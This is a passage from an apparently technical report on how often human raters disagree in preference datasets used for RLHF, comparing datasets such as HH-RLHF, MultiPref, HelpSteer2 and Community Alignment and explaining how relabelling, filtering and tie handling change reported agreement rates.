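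An auditor should then ask what the developer removed. If 300 of 1,000 twice-judged pairs have split votes and the developer drops them as unreliable, raw agreement rises from 70% to 100% even though no rater changed a judgment. Bai and colleagues applied a milder filter to HH-RLHF, discarding the comparisons with the weakest preferences. Each of those came from a single rater, so a weak preference did not show that other people would disagree, but the filter probably removed evenly matched pairs more often than others.

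In OpenAI's collective-alignment project, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and rated criteria for a good answer (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The project released the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion discourages religious commentary and another calls for Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and leaves out both of these, so someone who downloaded only that version would find little sign of the conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

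Many prompts had more than a dozen participants, but participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. The number of raters on a prompt can therefore be higher than the number who made a particular judgment about it.

Developers also remove some raters, and the reason matters. Meta's team removed more than 350 people from Community Alignment for failing quality checks. In one check, raters saw four responses, only one of them relevant, such as a school essay alongside a recipe, a joke and a cruise booking. No moral view would lead someone to choose the recipe, so this test catches carelessness without penalising dissent. On moral comparisons, a rule that removes raters who often disagree with the majority would penalise careful raters who hold minority views.

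### Responses too alike to divide people

A dataset can pass every check so far and still miss moral disagreement. Suppose a model always advises telling the dying parent the truth, and the two responses differ only in how gently they put it. Raters would then be voting on tone, and they might agree closely even if the same people would split 70/30 between honesty and silence. Collecting more votes on the pair would not reveal that split, because neither response recommends silence.

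Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing people with models. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as help talking to one's mother. For each prompt, they chose their favourite of four responses. One was a default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

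Most prompts used one of two value scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's average choices spread across both scales, with most near the middle.

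The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where each response fell. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. They matched only 41% of the human scores.

That percentage probably overstates how much people differ. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per scale, if the prompts were divided evenly between the scales, while each model answered every prompt. Someone choosing at random among the three selected responses would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale, so some of the spread among people must come from how few answers each person gave.

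A second measurement does not have this problem and matters more for dataset design. When the models produced four responses to a prompt by random sampling, the usual method, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response. Raters could not choose a value that no response in their set expressed.

The paper's proposed remedy is to ask one model for all four responses at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The paper calls this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%.

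To test whether this affects training, the researchers made three datasets from PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o was the rater and always chose the response closer to a given value. They trained models on its choices and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. A rate of 50% means training had no effect. The results below are for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model.

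| Value the rater favoured | One model, sampled repeatedly | PRISM's original responses from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The same artificial rater labelled every pair according to a single value, so a shortage of raters cannot explain the weak results in the first two columns. The responses in each pair were too similar. The paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from PRISM is too strong, since 62% is well above chance. Still, asking one model to vary its responses worked much better than sampling independently from 21 models.

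This is good evidence that similar responses can hide a preference, at least for these two broad scales, but weaker evidence that the remedy works in general. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show an improvement for other kinds of values, and the training experiment used no human votes. The models they tested include GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which newer models have overtaken, so the problem may be larger or smaller today.

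An auditor can check for this loss without any votes, for example by drawing 100 moral prompts, briefly noting what each response advises, and counting the pairs in which both responses give the same advice. Suppose 80 pairs do, and people would agree on those but split 70/30 on each of the other 20. The average disagreement rate would be 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.08, and it would be low mostly because the model's responses lack variety.

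People may disagree far more over deliberately varied responses, which present them with a choice of values, than over a chatbot's ordinary replies. Community Alignment partly allows for this by including one default response among the four in the first turn of each conversation. A designer who wants to measure both kinds of disagreement should record how each response was made and report the two kinds of pair separately.

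### Seven datasets compared

The table shows the results of these checks for seven datasets, including two from 2022 for historical context. OpenAI described its InstructGPT comparisons in a paper but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot count the votes.

| Dataset | Votes per pair | What the developer released | Form of the answer | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | 1 | Chosen and rejected responses, no rater identities | Choice between two, with strength | Independent samples |
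| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 1 for most pairs | No comparison data | Ranking of 4 to 9 | Independent samples |
| PRISM (2024) | 1 | Individual choices with rater profiles | Scores for up to four | 21 models, sampled independently in the first turn |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia, 2024) | 3 to 5 | Aggregated scores in the version Jha examined | Scores for each response | Several models |
| MultiPref (2024) | 4 | Individual votes, marked crowd or expert | Five-point scale with ties | Six models |
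| Community Alignment (Meta) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts, 1 on prompts that raters wrote | Individual choices with rater identities | Favourite of four | One model, mostly asked for diverse values |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 17 | Individual rankings with rater identities | Ranking of four | One set per prompt, written from different viewpoints |

Developers reported agreement rates for the first two datasets of about 63% for HH-RLHF and 72.6% for InstructGPT. These rates come from responses that more than one person judged, so they cannot show which single-vote pairs raters would have disagreed on.

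Zhang, Milli and colleagues also describe HH-RLHF as containing aggregated preferences. But each prompt had only one rater, so there were no votes to combine, and the missing information is which rater made each choice. Of the dataset's 115 raters, 28 produced most of the data, so without identities an outside analyst cannot tell how much of a pattern comes from a few prolific people.

The collective-alignment figure comes from dividing the release's 18,384 assessments by its 1,078 prompts. It is consistent with the study's design, in which about 1,000 people each saw up to 20 prompts. To try to avoid the problem of similar responses, OpenAI's researchers had a model describe different views of the ideal answer, wrote responses to match those views, and randomly chose four for each prompt. Random selection could still leave out an important view, so the last check applies here too.

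### What Community Alignment's overlap covers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment "the first preference dataset to include prompt-level overlap in annotators", meaning that several people judged the same prompt and responses. Taken literally, this is wrong, because MultiPref had four raters on every pair in 2024 and HelpSteer2 had three to five. The paper does not cite MultiPref, and its comparison table includes only HH-RLHF and PRISM. A footnote excludes DICES, an earlier dataset with several raters per conversation, because it concerns safety ratings. The conclusion makes the narrower claim that Community Alignment is the first dataset to combine overlap with written explanations for choices.

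The dataset has more votes on each shared prompt than MultiPref. If 90% of people favour one response in a pair, four raters will all agree 66% of the time, and ten will all agree 35% of the time, so ten votes are much more likely to reveal a small minority. MultiPref covers more pairs, with four votes on each of 10,461.

Only part of Community Alignment has several raters judging the same comparison. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and the 2,582 shared prompts account for at least 25,820 of them, or 11%. Raters overlap only in the first turn, because they wrote all the later messages themselves. The researchers prepared 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, so the 2,582 evidently count translations separately. Comparing French and Italian raters, for example, means comparing votes on different texts.

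For moral comparisons, the choice of shared prompts is a bigger limitation. The researchers generated them with instructions to avoid politics, human and civil rights, hate speech, misinformation, physical and mental health, and other subjects. The resulting prompts included writing help, travel, product recommendations, life advice and some philosophy. Raters who wrote their own prompts were invited to discuss things that mattered to them, including religion, family and politics. Much of the most morally charged material is therefore probably in the conversations where only one rater judged each set of responses.

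## Labelling a sample again to measure the disagreement that was missed

A team can estimate how much raters disagree across a single-rater dataset by collecting new votes on a random sample of its pairs. A thousand pairs are enough for a fairly precise average. Keeping the new votes comparable with the old ones is harder, and published relabelling studies have often changed the raters, the question or the pairs.

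### Collecting the new votes

Every pair in the dataset should be equally likely to enter the sample. Relabelling only the pairs that look difficult, such as those on which the first rater reported a weak preference, can overstate the disagreement rate. Suppose those pairs make up 20% of a dataset, and two raters would differ on 45% of them but on only 20% of the rest. The average disagreement rate is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.25, but a project that relabels only the difficult pairs will report 0.45. A project can still sample difficult pairs more heavily, as long as it weights each group's disagreement rate by that group's share of the dataset.

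The new raters should come from the same population as the original ones, and nobody should judge the same pair twice, because that would measure a person's consistency instead of disagreement between people. If the original raters are unavailable, the project should say who replaced them and collect two new votes on each pair. Suppose 50% of the original raters would advise telling the dying parent the truth, and 70% of the new ones would. An old vote and a new vote differ with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, which reflects both disagreement between people and the change of population. Two new votes differ with probability 0.42, which is the correct rate for the new raters. A clear gap between the two rates suggests that something changed, but similar rates do not rule out a change.

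Rules for removing raters also change the rater population. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed human feedback datasets with and without the raters who answered most inconsistently. Removing them reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a project applies a stricter quality check to its second round of raters than to its first, that difference alone may change the votes.

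The instructions, answer options and page layout should stay the same too. New raters should not see the first vote, and the project should shuffle the order of the two responses again. Shuffling is easy to forget with a dataset like HH-RLHF, which stores each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so displaying the pairs in file order always puts the original winner first.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should apply a preference the user stated earlier, includes a recheck of this kind. Each pair contains one situation where the preference should apply and one where it should not. Two people judged 200 pairs with the order randomised and the original labels hidden. Both confirmed the original labels on 180 pairs, and both reversed them on 16. They might have accepted some of those 16 labels if they had seen them. The sample included pairs the researchers had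 revised, and according to the paper, the sample's rates do not describe the original set of 1,227.

### How precise the estimate will be

If two votes differ on a share d of n pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

With 300 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0145 and the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 27% to 33%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. At the same disagreement rate, 250 pairs give a margin of 5.7 points and 4,000 pairs give one of 1.4 points. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so 1,000 pairs work about as well for a dataset of 200,000 as for one of 20,000.

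The formula is unreliable when disagreement is rare. If two raters agree on all 50 pairs, it gives a margin of zero, although a true disagreement rate of 6% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. A Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, works better in such cases.

An overall sample may also contain too few moral comparisons to estimate their disagreement rate precisely. If they make up 5% of the dataset, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will include about 50, and if the disagreement rate among those is 30%, the margin of error is almost 13 percentage points. A project that cares mainly about moral comparisons should identify them from the prompts and responses, without looking at the votes, and draw a separate random sample from them.

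These calculations treat each vote as a random draw from the rater population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this an idealised setting, though one researchers commonly assume when building reward models. The calculations also treat pairs as independent, which they are not if a few people supply most of the new votes. A single rater who always prefers the longer response can create disagreement on dozens of pairs. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between results from the same rater. If 20 people each judge 50 of the 1,000 pairs and ρ is only 0.02, the margin grows from 2.8 to 4.0 points. Spreading the work over 200 people would reduce it to about 3 points.

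### How often several raters miss a split

The interval above applies to the average disagreement rate. Finding out whether a particular pair is contested takes many more votes. If a share p of the population prefers one response, k randomly drawn raters will all choose the same response with probability

p^k + (1 − p)^k

On the dying-parent pair, where 30% of people prefer silence, two raters will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The table gives the probability that all raters agree for other minority sizes and numbers of raters.

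| Minority's share of the population | 2 raters | 3 raters | 4 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 73% | 66% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 16% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 0.2% |

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing some dissent, a project needs nine raters when the minority is 30% of the population and 29 when it is 10%. Even then, a single dissenting vote could be a rater's mistake.

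Two votes per pair give an unbiased estimate of the average disagreement rate, even though they miss dissent on some pairs. Two raters disagree on a 70/30 pair 42% of the time, which is its disagreement rate. But the share of pairs with *any* dissent rises with the number of raters. On a set of 70/30 pairs, it would be 42% with two raters, 63% with three, 75% with four and 83% with five, although the underlying split is the same. Published figures often report this share, so a dataset with more raters per pair can appear more contested than it is.

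### Two new votes on 720 HH-RLHF pairs

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, relabelled 720 response pairs from HH-RLHF, 360 each from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course at the University of Birmingham, who had an hour of training first. Two students judged each pair. They could choose either response or neither, and marked whether the better one was a little or much better.

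The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite responses on 19%. On the other 22%, exactly one of them had no preference. Kappa was 0.40. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be 3.6 points for the 41% of pairs with different answers and 2.9 points for the 19% with opposite ones.

Neither figure is directly comparable with results from a forced choice. The disagreement rate among pairs where both students named a winner is a closer match, and it can be calculated from the published numbers. Exactly one student had no preference on 22% of pairs (81% minus 59%). Since "no preference" made up 20% of all answers, both students must have given it on about 9% of pairs. That leaves 69% on which both named a winner, and they named opposite winners on about 28% of those. The agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's raters implies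 almost the same figure, 27%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev report results only for all 720 pairs together, so readers can't tell whether the students disagreed more about the harmlessness pairs, which are more likely to involve moral questions. The researchers have released their data, and someone could compare the two halves if the files identify them. However, each half has only 360 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points.

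The study is also a poor guide to how much the original raters would have disagreed. The students were a different group, and the researchers asked them to judge "quality" without defining it, partly to encourage varied interpretations, whereas Anthropic's raters had separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a request for help stealing a car, one student might take quality to mean usefulness and another safety. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about what "quality" means, and clearer instructions would reduce it.

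The same students also rated every response separately from 1 to 5. Average agreement barely changed. When the researchers inferred each student's preference from the two ratings, the students agreed on 54% of pairs, and kappa was 0.38. But only about a quarter of the pairs that were strongly contested in one format were strongly contested in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the individual pair. That may be too strong, because the students never repeated a task in the same format. Some pairs could have moved in or out of the contested group because a student answered differently the second time. A relabelling project should still keep the original format, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of the new format from raters' inconsistency.

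Language models would be a cheap replacement for the second human rater, but they did badly here. The researchers inferred preferences from the probabilities that open models with up to 8 billion parameters assigned to each response. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with weighted kappas above 0.8, and the overlap between the response pairs that models disagreed on and those that people disagreed on was below 7%. Asking models directly which response pairs would be difficult to judge worked no better. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but a project would need human votes on the same response pairs to find out.

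### What raters disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already have several votes per pair, so researchers can study disagreement in them without relabelling. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as having *diverging preferences* if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition. The paper's figure of "over 30%" is correct for the two datasets combined but not for HelpSteer2 alone.

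Both percentages are the share of pairs on which at least one rater dissented, so they overstate how often two people would disagree. If raters had to pick a winner and every preference counted, dissent among four raters on 39% of pairs would mean that two raters would disagree on about 20% to 23% of pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested examples from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the full set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the columns below do not add up to 100%.

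| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
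| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Refusals are the item on the list closest to moral comparisons. In one MultiPref example, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. Refusals appear far more often in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2's come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. A low rate of moral disagreement in a general dataset may only mean that few of its prompts raise moral questions.

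The exact percentages are uncertain. With 100 examples, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters for their reasons, so a rater who rejected a long, preachy answer because of its moral view could easily be counted in the "length" row.

### When experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners

Jha, an independent researcher, used MultiPref to test whether the choice of rater pool changes the labels. The two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time. To avoid relying on a tie-breaking rule, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups still gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

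A smaller comparison gave similar results. In MT-Bench, another dataset of human preferences between model responses, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts both judged some of the same items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous within itself.

Jha treats the 9.2% as evidence that the choice of pool matters, but ordinary disagreement within a single population could produce the same number. Suppose all four raters come from one population that splits 82/18 on every pair, and a project divides them at random into two teams of two. Among the pairs where both teams are unanimous, the teams will name opposite winners with probability

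2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 9%

Comparing the real result with many random divisions of the same four votes would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise, but Jha does not report this comparison. Better evidence that the pools differ comes from elsewhere in the paper, where three language models judged a sample of the pairs. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both about equally.

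The experts and crowdworkers disagreed on individual pairs, but their votes put MultiPref's six models in the same order. A model's position depends on its average result over thousands of pairs, and reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out. Switching pools changed a model's win rate by about 2 points on average, and most neighbouring models were further apart than that. Even so, when Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples. Jha estimates that the chance would be 86% for ten models spread over the same range.

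A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about the labels on individual pairs, which developers use to train reward models. Jha suggests that reward models would inherit the disagreement but did not train any to test this. The paper is an August 2026 preprint, and its code is due for release only after a venue accepts the paper, so the results still need independent confirmation.

### Why figures for the same dataset differ

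The results for MultiPref range from 2.5% to 50.1%, although all of them come from the same four votes per pair.

| What counts as disagreement | Pairs included | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts give different answers | All 10,461 | 50.1% |
| Raters prefer different responses, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences | About 10,000 | 39% |
| Raters strongly prefer opposite responses | 500 held out for testing | 15% |
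| Experts and crowdworkers give different answers | 2,885 where both groups are unanimous | 23.6% |
| Experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners | 2,885 where both groups are unanimous | 9.2% |
| Experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners, with a split group counted as a tie | All 10,461 | 2.5% |

Differences in how ties are treated account for much of the range. A comparison where one expert picks a winner and the other sees a tie adds to the 50.1% but not to a count of opposite winners. The strength scale also matters, since counting a disagreement only when both preferences are strong cuts Zhang and colleagues' rate in the test set from 36% to 15%.

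The 9.2% and the 2.5% describe the same set of about 265 pairs, in which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners. If a split group counts as a tie, this can happen only where both groups are unanimous. The reversals make up 9.2% of those unanimous pairs and 2.5% of all pairs in MultiPref. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. That is a reasonable guess about the harder pairs, but it would be a mistake to report that 9.2% of MultiPref has opposite winners.

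Some researchers report the average size of the majority instead. Halpern and colleagues give 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries. This measure also depends on the number of raters, because a few votes rarely divide evenly even when the population does. Four raters voting by coin toss would produce an average majority of 69%, and ten would produce 62%. MultiPref's figure is lower than the average for four random votes, so it presumably reflects how the researchers converted ties and slight preferences into votes.

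Filtering can change the figures even more. For the *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had three raters score each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then kept only the three scores that agreed most. They also clarified the guidelines, and their contractor removed raters who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness then rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Finally, they dropped the pairs that still had large differences, about 10% of the samples, which raised kappa to 0.791. In all, they excluded about half of the scores they had collected.

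Some of that improvement is probably real, because clearer guidelines reduce misunderstandings. But keeping only the three closest of five scores raises measured agreement even when the raters disagree. With a choice between two responses, at least three of any five votes match, so the same rule would make every contested pair look unanimous. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that differences can come from personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and chose their cut-off as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

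Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They restored the contested samples and measured agreement on the difference between the two responses' scores, not on each score separately. The restored votes are now public in the "disagreements" folder of the HelpSteer2 release, which is a better starting point for studying disagreement than the main files.

Adding raters only where the first ones disagree also means that an analyst who pools all comparisons between raters will count the contested samples too heavily. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 raters per sample, so if every sample had either three or five, about 20% had five. Five raters form ten pairs and three raters form only three, so that 20% would supply 46% of all comparisons. Using only the first three scores on every sample avoids this problem, provided the project recorded the order in which they arrived.

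A project that relabels its own data can prevent most of this confusion by publishing a table of how often each combination of answers occurred before any filtering. For two raters who can choose A, B or a tie, the table has nine cells. Readers can use it to calculate the strict rate, the rate of opposite winners or kappa, and compare the result with published figures that use the same definition.

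## How much moral disagreement repeated labelling has found

Relabelling studies of response pairs have mostly found disagreement about length, formatting and general quality. Evidence about moral disagreement has to come from studies where several people judged the same value-laden item. The few usable results suggest that two people disagree on about 30% to 40% of items that researchers chose for their moral content. That range comes from one small measurement and one indirect calculation, so it is only a starting guess for designers.

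No published study appears to have relabelled the moral response pairs in a training dataset, or compared moral with non-moral pairs using the same design. In the closest studies, people chose between actions, rated the harm in a request, or ranked responses to prompts that researchers expected to be contested.

### Choosing what to do in everyday dilemmas

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, came closest to a controlled comparison, although they collected the judgments to test whether language models treat demographic groups fairly. They adapted 100 scenarios from DailyDilemmas, a 2025 collection of everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students, and must either stay silent or report it.

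Three people independently chose an action for each dilemma, first from the description alone and then again after reading one bad consequence of each option. They also marked which option would be better for a particular person in the story, regardless of which was right. In the example, that person is the bullying teacher, who is better off if the friend stays silent.

| Question about the same 100 dilemmas | Fleiss' kappa | Average raw agreement | Disagreement rate | Dilemmas with a 2–1 split |
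|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action to take, from the description alone | 0.32 | 66% | 0.34 | 51 |
| Which action to take, after reading the consequences | 0.36 | 68% | 0.32 | 48 |
| Which action is better for the person described | 0.92 | 96% | 0.04 | 6 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. The paper reports the kappas, and the other columns are calculated from the agreement it reports between each pair of raters. When three people choose between two options, every disagreement is a 2–1 split, so two of the three pairs of raters disagree. The share of split dilemmas is therefore one and a half times the average rate of disagreement between two raters.

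The same raters, given the same dilemmas and the same two options, disagreed roughly eight times as often over what to do as over who would benefit. Carelessness is probably not the reason, because careless raters would also have disagreed about who benefits. Missing information about outcomes also explains little, since reading the consequences reduced the number of split dilemmas only from 51 to 48, although raters saw just one consequence per option.

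A single-rater design would have recorded one choice for each dilemma and no sign of the splits. When three raters split 2–1, a rater picked at random has a one in three chance of being the dissenter, so about 17 of the 100 recorded choices would have contradicted the majority.

With 100 dilemmas, the margin of error on the rate of 0.34 is about 6.5 percentage points. That margin accounts only for the choice of dilemmas. Three people can't represent a population, and another three might agree noticeably more or less. The options were also short phrases, whereas a chatbot's response can advise reporting the friend and also acknowledge the value of the friendship. Some raters who would stay silent themselves might prefer that response for its kindness, so real response pairs could produce more or less disagreement than short phrases.

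A disagreement rate of 34% is only modestly higher than the 27% to 28% implied by InstructGPT's raters and by the students who relabelled HH-RLHF pairs. The amount of disagreement is therefore a poor way to identify moral comparisons. An agreement statistic counts a dispute over bullet points the same as a dispute over whether to report a friend.

### One hundred ratings of each request

The three raters in the dilemma study could reveal a split but not its size. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. Participants imagined that the assistant would answer helpfully and accurately, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children.

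Every participant rated every request, in a random order, so, unlike in PRISM, differences between participants cannot come from seeing different material. The researchers excluded eight further participants who failed attention checks. These checks told people to give a rating within a stated range, so they did not penalise unusual moral views.

The researchers looked for requests that would divide people. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed requests, running from harmless to clearly harmful. In one series about guns, the mildest version is a question about the legal steps for buying one, the middle version is a question about whether private sales are really untraceable, and the last is a request for a guide to trafficking. An algorithm then picked 150 requests, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two extremes.

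Participants largely agreed about clear cases. The researchers included six extra requests as a check, and the harmful ones averaged 92 while the benign ones averaged 7. Ratings varied most for versions in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One of the most contested requests asked which objects academic papers most often document in self-harm incidents. A researcher, a nurse or someone in danger might well ask that.

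A single-rater design would have stored one number for each request. Depending on the rater, the self-harm question could have been recorded as a 20, which looks harmless, or an 80, which looks dangerous, with no sign that other people had answered very differently.

Li and colleagues report the variance and entropy of the ratings (entropy measures how evenly they are spread), but not what share of people took each side. The spread of ratings also does not determine how often people would disagree in comparisons. If one person rates two requests 30 and 50, and another rates them 60 and 80, they are 30 points apart on both requests but agree about which is worse.

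The individual ratings could provide a more comparable figure. The 150 requests form 11,175 pairs, and each participant's ratings imply which request in a pair is more harmful, unless the two are tied. An analyst could therefore calculate a support share from about 100 people for each pair. The result would still concern requests, not responses, and someone may consider a question dangerous but still prefer a careful answer to a refusal.

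### Ranking responses to contested prompts

For each prompt in OpenAI's collective-alignment project, about 17 people ranked four responses written to reflect different views. The researchers based the prompts on parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. They chose parts they thought people could plausibly see as subjective, including those on fairness, expressing opinions on contested questions and when to refuse a request.

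OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that participants "largely agree" with the Spec, but they could still often disagree with each other. If 80% of participants sided with the Spec on every question, two randomly chosen participants would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Hitzig and colleagues calculated how often raters agreed on the dataset from this project, but only in a follow-up study. They plotted the result as a dotted line on a chart and did not state the number in the text. Two other published results allow a rough estimate.

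In the follow-up, 982 people ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. The researchers scored the responses against criteria from the original participants. When two responses had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

Suppose a majority of size m prefers one response in every pair. The scores pick the majority's favourite on 75% of pairs and the other response on 25%, so they match an individual rater with probability

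0.75m + 0.25(1 − m)

If "a little over 60%" means 61%, then m is 0.72 and the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.40. Reading the phrase as 60% gives 0.42, and reading it as 63% gives 0.36. These rates are calculated from OpenAI's results; OpenAI did not report them. The calculations assume that every pair splits in the same proportion and that the crowd's average ranking is equivalent to a majority vote. Both assumptions are only approximately true.

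The disagreement in the follow-up may also have had little to do with morals. Its three responses were the original crowd favourite and two rewrites of it, one guided by the participants' criteria and one meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Many raters probably ranked them on coverage and wording. The first study's responses differed more in viewpoint, but Hitzig and colleagues do not give an agreement figure for it. An outside analyst could calculate one from the individual rankings, which are public, and this may be the easiest way to improve the evidence on moral response pairs.

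The participants' criteria also record reasons that a bare choice leaves out. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants' average ratings favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds the manager. A response could perhaps do both, but many would have to lean towards one. A vote for a polite refusal would not show whether the rater liked the refusal or the politeness. The core version of the dataset contains neither criterion.

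Community Alignment, with at least ten raters on 2,582 prompts, looks like another natural place to find a disagreement rate. The main text of Zhang, Milli and colleagues presents this overlap as a resource for other researchers and gives no such rate. Anyone who calculates one should remember that raters chose a favourite from four responses. If the four attract 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of raters, two people choose different favourites with probability

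1 − 0.4² − 0.3² − 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.70

That high figure is not directly comparable with one for pairs, because random choice among four options would produce 0.75, while the maximum for pairs is 0.50. The shared prompts also left out politics, rights and health, so even a carefully calculated rate would be weak evidence about moral comparisons.

### Labels for safety, abuse and moral content

Researchers had collected many judgments of the same sensitive text before these preference datasets appeared. In DICES, a 2023 dataset by Aroyo and colleagues, at least 60 raters judged the safety of each chatbot conversation. D3CODE, published by Davani and colleagues in 2024, contains judgments of offensiveness on about 4,500 sentences from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. If either dataset had used one rater per item, each label would have depended on who happened to read that item.

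Li and colleagues point out that DICES, unlike PluriHarms, did not systematically look for cases likely to divide people. This difference would probably produce more disagreement in PluriHarms even if the two groups of raters had the same views.

Raters agree fairly often on some value-laden questions. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a paper on combining human judgments, reanalysed ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse labels for conversations with two chatbots. Eight raters labelled its 2,894 responses, with an average of 3.3 labels per response. Pairs of raters agreed 84.4% of the time, and the raters were unanimous on 78.4% of responses.

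If two raters each independently labelled 90% of responses as harmless, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so the ConvAbuse figure could be due in large part to how many responses were harmless.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, studied a different kind of moral judgment, using 35,108 tweets in which trained raters had marked the moral values each tweet expressed. The possible values were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with a corresponding vice. Three to eight raters labelled each tweet. Ren and colleagues describe agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, as low to moderate, and lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

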